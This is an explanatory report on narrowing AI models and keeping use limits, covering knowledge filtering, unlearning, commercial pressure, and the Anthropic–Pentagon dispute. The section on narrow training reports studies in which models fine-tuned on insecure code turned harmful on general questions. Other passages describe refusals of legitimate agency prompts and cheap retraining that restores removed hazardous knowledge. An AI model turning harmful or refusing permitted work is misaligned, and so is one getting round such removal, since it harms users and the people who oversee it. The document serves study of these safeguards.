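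Michaud and colleagues tried both methods to make a model specialised in Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and compared the resulting models with small ones they had distilled from a larger Llama or trained from scratch. For a given final size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python code best. Pruning also beat distillation on a simpler task, recognising handwritten even digits.

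Making a model smaller by pruning doesn't prove that it has lost its other abilities. The researchers chose which neurons to delete by estimating how much each contributed to predicting Python, but deleting neurons at random worked about as well after some repair training. This suggests that Llama doesn't keep its Python skills in a separate set of neurons, or at least not in one that their method could find. In the networks trained on switches and digits, they sometimes pruned as much as they could while keeping one skill and could still partly recover another they had meant to remove. An extra training step that pushed unneeded connections towards zero fixed this in the small networks. The researchers did not test what the Python models could still do outside Python, so a maker could not cite this work as evidence that a pruned model is safe from misuse.

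### Removing a field of knowledge

Developers can instead accept a broad model and remove only the knowledge that worries them most. A model that has never read about virology can still write essays and computer programs, so the maker of a booking assistant would still have to restrict it to booking. But a developer can remove the knowledge once for all its customers.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. Software first searched each document for terms from a list. In the stricter version, which also took less computing, the researchers discarded every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In the other version, they used a small classifier to restore harmless documents during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than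 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one harder form of a test of weapons-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

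A model without medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the word-filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. But it was worse at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. A booking assistant built this way might recognise that a patient had asked something medical, but it would be bad at telling whether the message described a heart attack or a rash.

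Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that more than half of the documents O'Brien's classifier flags are harmless when it is set to catch 98% of the relevant ones. Their own method tolerates some mislabelling. They reserve a few parts of the network for biology and let text labelled as biology change only those parts. What the model learns from unlabelled biology text also tends to end up there. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero. In a model with 254 million parameters, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

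Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* to get several models from one training run. They added removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. A developer could supply the cybersecurity module to a security firm and leave it out for everyone else. Covering five combinations of abilities took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those from filtering.

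Unlearning is cheaper because the developer alters a finished model. One common method, RMU, trains the model to scramble its internal representation of text on the unwanted subject while leaving other text alone, but much of the knowledge remains recoverable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that after modest retraining, accuracy on the forgotten subjects rose by 27 percentage points in a model altered by RMU and by 30 in one altered by a variant of it. Some other altered models recovered little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities. A developer that tests only whether the forgotten ability returns could mistake such a model for a safe one.

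### Whether removed abilities return

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those methods, but did not affect the filtered models.

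*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could overcome that resistance and undo the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get. Their own dataset and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make.

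In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues kept viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins, a field where most of the relevant data is public. Bigger models lost more ability and cost more to restore, but restoring even a 3-billion-parameter model cost under $80. Training on measurements of permitted, non-viral proteins also restored part of the missing ability, so a customer adapting a filtered model for honest work might weaken the restriction by accident.

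In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make removal last longer. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. In a model with about a billion parameters, undoing the removal took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the increase was only threefold. But every method they tested eventually failed, and at the computing prices that Maiwald and colleagues use, training on 2.09 million tokens would cost about four cents.

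| Experiment | What the training restored | Tokens needed after unlearning | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Prediction of biology text | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters | Prediction of medical text | 0.15 million (with filtering too) | 0.10 million for documents, 0.23 million for words | 2.09 million |

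The two experiments' estimates of how long filtering lasts differ by a factor of several hundred. The experiments used different subjects, training text and attacks, and Glarou and Jaggi looked for the training settings that would restore the ability fastest. The results also depend on the test. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model regained its ability to predict medical text fairly soon, but it still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model at the end of the longest attack. Anyone claiming that a model "cannot" do something therefore has to state which test it failed and how much retraining it withstood.

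Retraining matters most when the weights are public or stolen. If the hospital's patients can only type messages, they can't retrain the model, so the removal of an ability has to withstand only what they type. But patients may supply the missing knowledge themselves, and an agent with a search tool could find it on its own. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the removed biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

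Filtering also removes facts more reliably than habits. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably stop models from producing it, perhaps because rudeness needs no specialised knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering might remove a model's knowledge of drug doses but not its tendency to offer a diagnosis.

### Narrow training with broad effects

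Developers usually make a specialist model by fine-tuning a general one on examples of the chosen task. This leaves most of the general model's other abilities in place and can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the flawed code as educational.

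A maker that tested such a coding assistant only on code would find the security flaws but miss the other changes. Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, and says its cause remains contested. One theory is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona latent in the model, and another is that the model picks up the intent the examples imply. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models tested became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, including one of bad medical advice. One of the four had learned from filtered text, which gave it no meaningful protection.

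By contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement may come from the fact that they required the effect to recur when they repeated the training. They also found that models usually mastered the task before misbehaving, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. But early stopping may not always remove the misalignment completely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that, in the same experiments, it removed the effect in one model but only suppressed it in another.

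A maker with clean examples probably faces little risk, judging by the secure-code result. But makers often collect examples from real work, which contains mistakes, and these experiments don't establish how many mistakes are too many. A cautious maker would therefore test its fine-tuned specialist model with some questions on unrelated subjects before release, so a narrow claim doesn't remove all of the testing it was supposed to make unnecessary.

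### What a specialist saves

The saving is clearest for misuse. If the model behind the hospital's letter-writer can't help with a cyberattack, a criminal who gets past the filters gains little. The hospital can then argue that the model is unable to help, whatever the user types, as long as the user can't supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that resistance to retraining could support such arguments even when the developer keeps the weights private, because it is evidence that the knowledge is absent rather than hidden.

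None of this shows that the letters are right. Removing the model's knowledge of virology won't make it less likely to omit the date for stopping a blood thinner, so the hospital still needs just as many test letters to show that such omissions are rare. Removing one field can also damage a related one, as happened to biology when Rathi and Radford removed medicine, so the hospital may also have to check that the model has kept the knowledge its task needs.

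A maker that trains its own specialist model also gives up the chance to share evidence about it with other makers, so it has to pay for the whole examination itself. However, a small model with few abilities should need a shorter examination.

Few studies directly compare the performance of specialist and general models. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any field are now general ones, and that the best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and cooking. Leitão Filho and colleagues expect a specialist model with a billion parameters to beat a general model a hundred times larger on structural mechanics, but they haven't tested this. Their better examples are AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and GraphCast, which forecasts weather. Both take structured data as input and were trained on large amounts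 of reliable data. The same is true of models that read bone age, but not of models that write letters.

Computing is often a small part of what a model costs to build. One pass through Mini-Enedina's training data would cost less than a dollar, and training a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $75,000. These estimates use the prices in Maiwald and colleagues and a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token. But O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a four-choice biology test, and they say that their models can't compete with others of the same size. A competitive model would need much more computing, as well as data and staff.

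Suppose a specialist costs F more to build than a scoped general-purpose model, but saves S on testing filters and other controls. If each request costs b on the general model and a on the specialist, the specialist pays for itself after

(F − S) / (b − a) requests.

If F is $2 million, S is $500,000, and the costs per request are 0.2 cents and 0.02 cents, that takes about 830 million requests. The national booking assistant, with a million requests a day, would reach that number in a little over two years, if the general model did not become cheaper in the meantime. A hospital that writes 1,000 letters a day would need more than 2,000 years.

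For most language tasks, it is probably cheaper for a large developer to remove knowledge of a few dangerous fields from a general model, spreading the cost over all its customers, and for each maker to then scope that model to its own task. Since the remaining abilities are less dangerous, each maker can tolerate more leakage and needs less evidence that its filters work. But some makers need the abilities that others would want removed, such as cybersecurity for a security company or medicine for a hospital. They have to rely on modules for approved customers or on the controls around the model.

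## What does commercial pressure do to use limits?

A company that narrows its product's use spends less on assurance but loses customers, and the lost sales can easily outweigh the saving. Suppose the maker of the invented bone-age program would spend $10 million on evidence for all 60 combinations of age band, X-ray machine and clinic. If narrowing to five combinations saves 55%, as in the earlier example, the evidence costs $4.5 million. Each hospital that buys the program brings in $20,000 after other expenses. The table shows the maker's profit if 1,000 hospitals would buy the widest version, and if 10,000 would.

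| Claim | Hospitals it suits | Assurance cost | Profit if 1,000 would buy | Profit if 10,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 combinations | 100% | $10 million | $10 million | $190 million |
| The five most common | 80% | $4.5 million | $11.5 million | $155.5 million |
| Five average ones | 8.3% | $4.5 million | A loss of $2.8 million | $12.2 million |

In the smaller market, the narrow claim is more profitable if it suits at least 72.5% of the hospitals. In the larger market it has to suit about 97%, because the saving is still $5.5 million but each percentage point of the market lost is worth ten times as much. A limit that helped a young product reach the market can therefore reduce profit once the product sells well.

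This pressure does no harm if the maker pays for the missing evidence and applies for a wider approval, as Waymo does when it adds a city. The danger is that the maker will instead sell to everyone with only the narrow evidence. In the smaller market, that would raise its profit from $10 million to $15.5 million. In the larger market, it would add less than 3%, so a successful company has less to gain from skipping the tests, though it may still want to avoid the delay.

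### Customers who want more

A hospital may prefer one general product to several narrow ones. Suppose five specialised programs cost $30,000 a year each, and the hospital spends another $10,000 a year on each for contracts, security reviews and training. A general assistant that did all five jobs for $90,000 a year, plus $10,000 for the same overheads, would cut the annual bill from $200,000 to $100,000. The hospital might choose it even if it did each job slightly worse and nobody had gathered evidence to support using it for any of them.

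Users also find valuable uses before anyone has tested them, as doctors do with new drugs. If clinics start asking an AI approved for note-taking to make diagnoses and find that this saves time, its maker can test the new use, block it or ignore it. Testing may take a year and blocking takes away something customers have come to rely on, while ignoring the new use does the maker no harm at first.

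Competition makes it even harder to block a new use, because the customers who value that use most can switch to a rival that permits it. A law that binds every maker removes this disadvantage, but a company can't remove it alone.

A large customer can go further and ask a maker to lift a limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a mild example. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to allow uses that suited the agency's work. That was probably sensible, since public-health staff can have good reasons to ask questions that a general filter blocks.

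### Advice and action

Some limits restrict what a system may do on its own but not which subjects it may handle. A model that only drafts discharge letters is easier to assure than one that sends them, because a doctor can catch its mistakes. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI confined to giving information or advice will lose to AI that acts.

Companies have an economic reason to drop limits that require human review. If doctors spend two minutes checking each of a hospital's 1,000 daily letters, they spend about 33 hours a day on checking. A rival product that sends letters unchecked saves all of that time. In fields such as trading, advice may also be worthless by the time a person approves it.

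The other reason is that the ability to act may make a system more intelligent as well as more useful. Gwern expects this because such a system can learn which data to examine, which calculations to run and which outside tools to consult. If so, a developer that withholds those powers would get worse advice as well as slower action.

This second claim is easier to dispute. Language models learn a great deal from predicting a fixed body of text, so a developer can build a capable adviser without letting it take actions. The economic prediction has held up better, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this competition to business sense and user demand.

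Even so, the argument applies mainly to limits that keep a person in charge of each step, and gives much less reason to expect limits on subject or place to fail. For example, automated trading programs buy and sell without human approval, but only in certain markets and up to certain sums, and Waymo's cars drive themselves within a set area. A maker under pressure to let its product act on its own may therefore be able to keep the product's domain narrow, but it will need stronger evidence because nobody will check the output.

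### Drive Pilot and the price of a narrow approval

Mercedes tried to sell private motorists Drive Pilot, a narrow "Level 3" system. At Level 3, the car drives itself without supervision under stated conditions, so the driver may look away but must take over when asked. American drivers had ten seconds to do so, according to EVMagz.

TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the system worked only on specific stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Owners paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year. An owner who spent 20 minutes in suitable traffic on 100 days a year would have paid $75 for each hour they could look away from the road, in addition to the price of the hardware.

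In January 2026 news broke that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon. This removed the only "eyes-off" system for personal cars in America, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. A news report quoted on Slashdot says Mercedes called the withdrawal temporary and cited middling demand and high production costs. EVMagz credits similar reasons to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* and adds technical complexity.

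Other carmakers reached the same conclusion. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, after its head of research said demand was too weak to make the technology profitable. Stellantis shelved a similar programme in 2025, citing high cost, limited consumer interest and the complexity of validation. For Stellantis, at least, assurance was too expensive even for a narrow use.

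The companies' statements document weak demand and high costs. It is reasonable to infer that the narrow conditions caused the weak demand. S&P Global observes that conditions and geography still constrained Drive Pilot after Mercedes raised the system's maximum speed in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph). In a June 2025 service notice, Mercedes-Benz USA announced an update that made the system available in more situations, including some construction zones. Mercedes was widening the limits, but evidently too slowly to satisfy its customers.

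The revised S-Class instead has a system that helps with steering, speed and navigation while the driver keeps watching the road. Mercedes has replaced a strong claim about a few roads with a weaker claim about a system that drivers can use far more often. Both approaches make assurance cheaper by claiming less, but the second relies on the driver to catch mistakes, as Tesla's Autopilot did. Mercedes is still pursuing stronger claims, and its representatives told WardsAuto that engineers were working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, which would cover ordinary motorway driving.

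### Military limits that companies removed

AI developers have also loosened limits they set themselves. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024 (The Intercept, 2024). The new version still banned using the company's products to harm oneself or others, and gave weapons development as an example, but no longer mentioned the military.

OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules that were easier to remember. The Decoder reported that the company's spokesperson would not say whether the ban on harming others ruled out all military use. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the new wording could open a lucrative defence market. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive, but OpenAI did not cite one.

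Google followed in February 2025, removing from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Two of its executives explained the change partly by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is better documented because it went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model.

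In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This is an ordinary reason for a use limit, because the maker is declining to claim something its tests don't support. He objected to mass surveillance partly on the grounds that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which would be true even if the model never made a mistake.

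The Pentagon held that elected and appointed officials decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends this view. The institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says it may not embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Pentagon officials also feared that Anthropic might alter the model or make it stop working. Anthropic answered that it can't access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut its evidence in the California case.

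On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" and gave it three days to accept. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In an April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an appeals court said Anthropic's refusal had prompted one of the designations.

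Judges have since disagreed about the government's motive. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that the Pentagon had praised the company and granted it high security clearances while the same limits were in force, and that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

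On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. The law in this case, passed in 2018, is broader, and the majority read it to cover a supplier that manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

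The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both judgments can stand for now.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

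Meanwhile, suppliers with looser terms replaced a stricter one. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon cleared eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks. Claude had at first been the only AI model available there. The Pentagon said the companies had agreed to "any lawful use", according to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald. These reports don't establish that the companies loosened their terms to win the contracts.

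Anthropic estimated that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. One partner had already switched to a competing model for its work on an FDA contract.

Most makers will never face pressure of this kind, because a private customer can't brand its supplier a security risk. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that a government dissatisfied with the model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But one of the appeals court's arguments would also apply to ordinary buyers. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break to avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. A use limit creates work for the buyer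 as well as the maker, and the buyer can avoid that work by choosing a product without one.

### Who answers for a medical mistake

Makers have less reason to abandon a use limit if they must pay for harm caused by uses outside it. Responsibility for generative AI devices in medicine is in dispute, and Vaidya reports that groups representing healthcare providers want it to fall on developers rather than doctors.

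Suppose each use of a medical chatbot outside its approval earns the maker $1 and causes $1.50 of expected harm. If courts make the maker and the doctor each pay half the cost of that harm, the maker still gains an average of 25 cents per use. It then has a financial incentive to state a narrow use, save on testing and leave the limit unenforced. The maker would lose money on these uses, and so have a financial reason to block them, only if it had to pay more than two-thirds of the cost.

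If developers bore all the responsibility, doctors would have less reason to check an answer or respect the limit. Doctors also know things that developers can't, because they see the patient. It might work better to hold developers responsible for errors within the approved use and for predictable misuse they could have prevented, and doctors responsible for knowingly going beyond that use. Courts would still have to decide what was predictable.

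Industry's comments to the FDA partly support narrow claims. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and healthcare systems, wants the agency to test specific tasks under defined conditions of use. It objects to broad assessments of "competency", which might imply that a product has general, human-like ability. It also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects treatment. This could reduce the evidence a maker must supply, but the product's safety would then depend on how carefully that person reviews its outputs.

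The Chamber also warns about sharp boundaries between risk categories. If a small difference in how a maker describes its product leads to much heavier obligations, makers may "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but the warning is plausible. A company could reword "start this medicine" as "patients like you often start this medicine" without making the advice any safer.

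### What helps a limit survive

Lawsuits and fines may come late, as with Tesla, or be small compared with a company's sales, as with Pfizer. Insurers could act earlier. If a malpractice insurer refused to cover unapproved uses of software, a clinic would have a reason to avoid them before anyone was hurt. The insurer could charge extra for those uses instead, but it would need to estimate their risk, which is hard when nobody has tested them.

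Payment rules have a better record, judging by Pennsylvania's check on pain patches. Health insurers could make a similar check on software billed per scan. A maker whose customers depend on those payments would then have good reason to claim only approved uses for its software.

Reputation can also protect a limit, although it is hard to separate from conviction. Anthropic kept its two military restrictions at great expense, and told the court that abandoning them would erode its founding purpose. But Heidy Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accused the company of dropping its "veneer of safety" when it amended a core safety principle amid growing competition. Reputation mainly protects limits that the public has heard of. Few people would notice if the maker of a note-taker stopped enforcing a rule against suggesting diagnoses.

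Some buyers insist on certified products, which gives makers a commercial reason to pay for assurance. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and it tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Yet the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on use. Buyers may want evidence that a product is secure and works well without wanting limits on how they use it. Their demand for certificates protects a use limit only if they lose something by exceeding it, as a drone operator could lose permission to fly.
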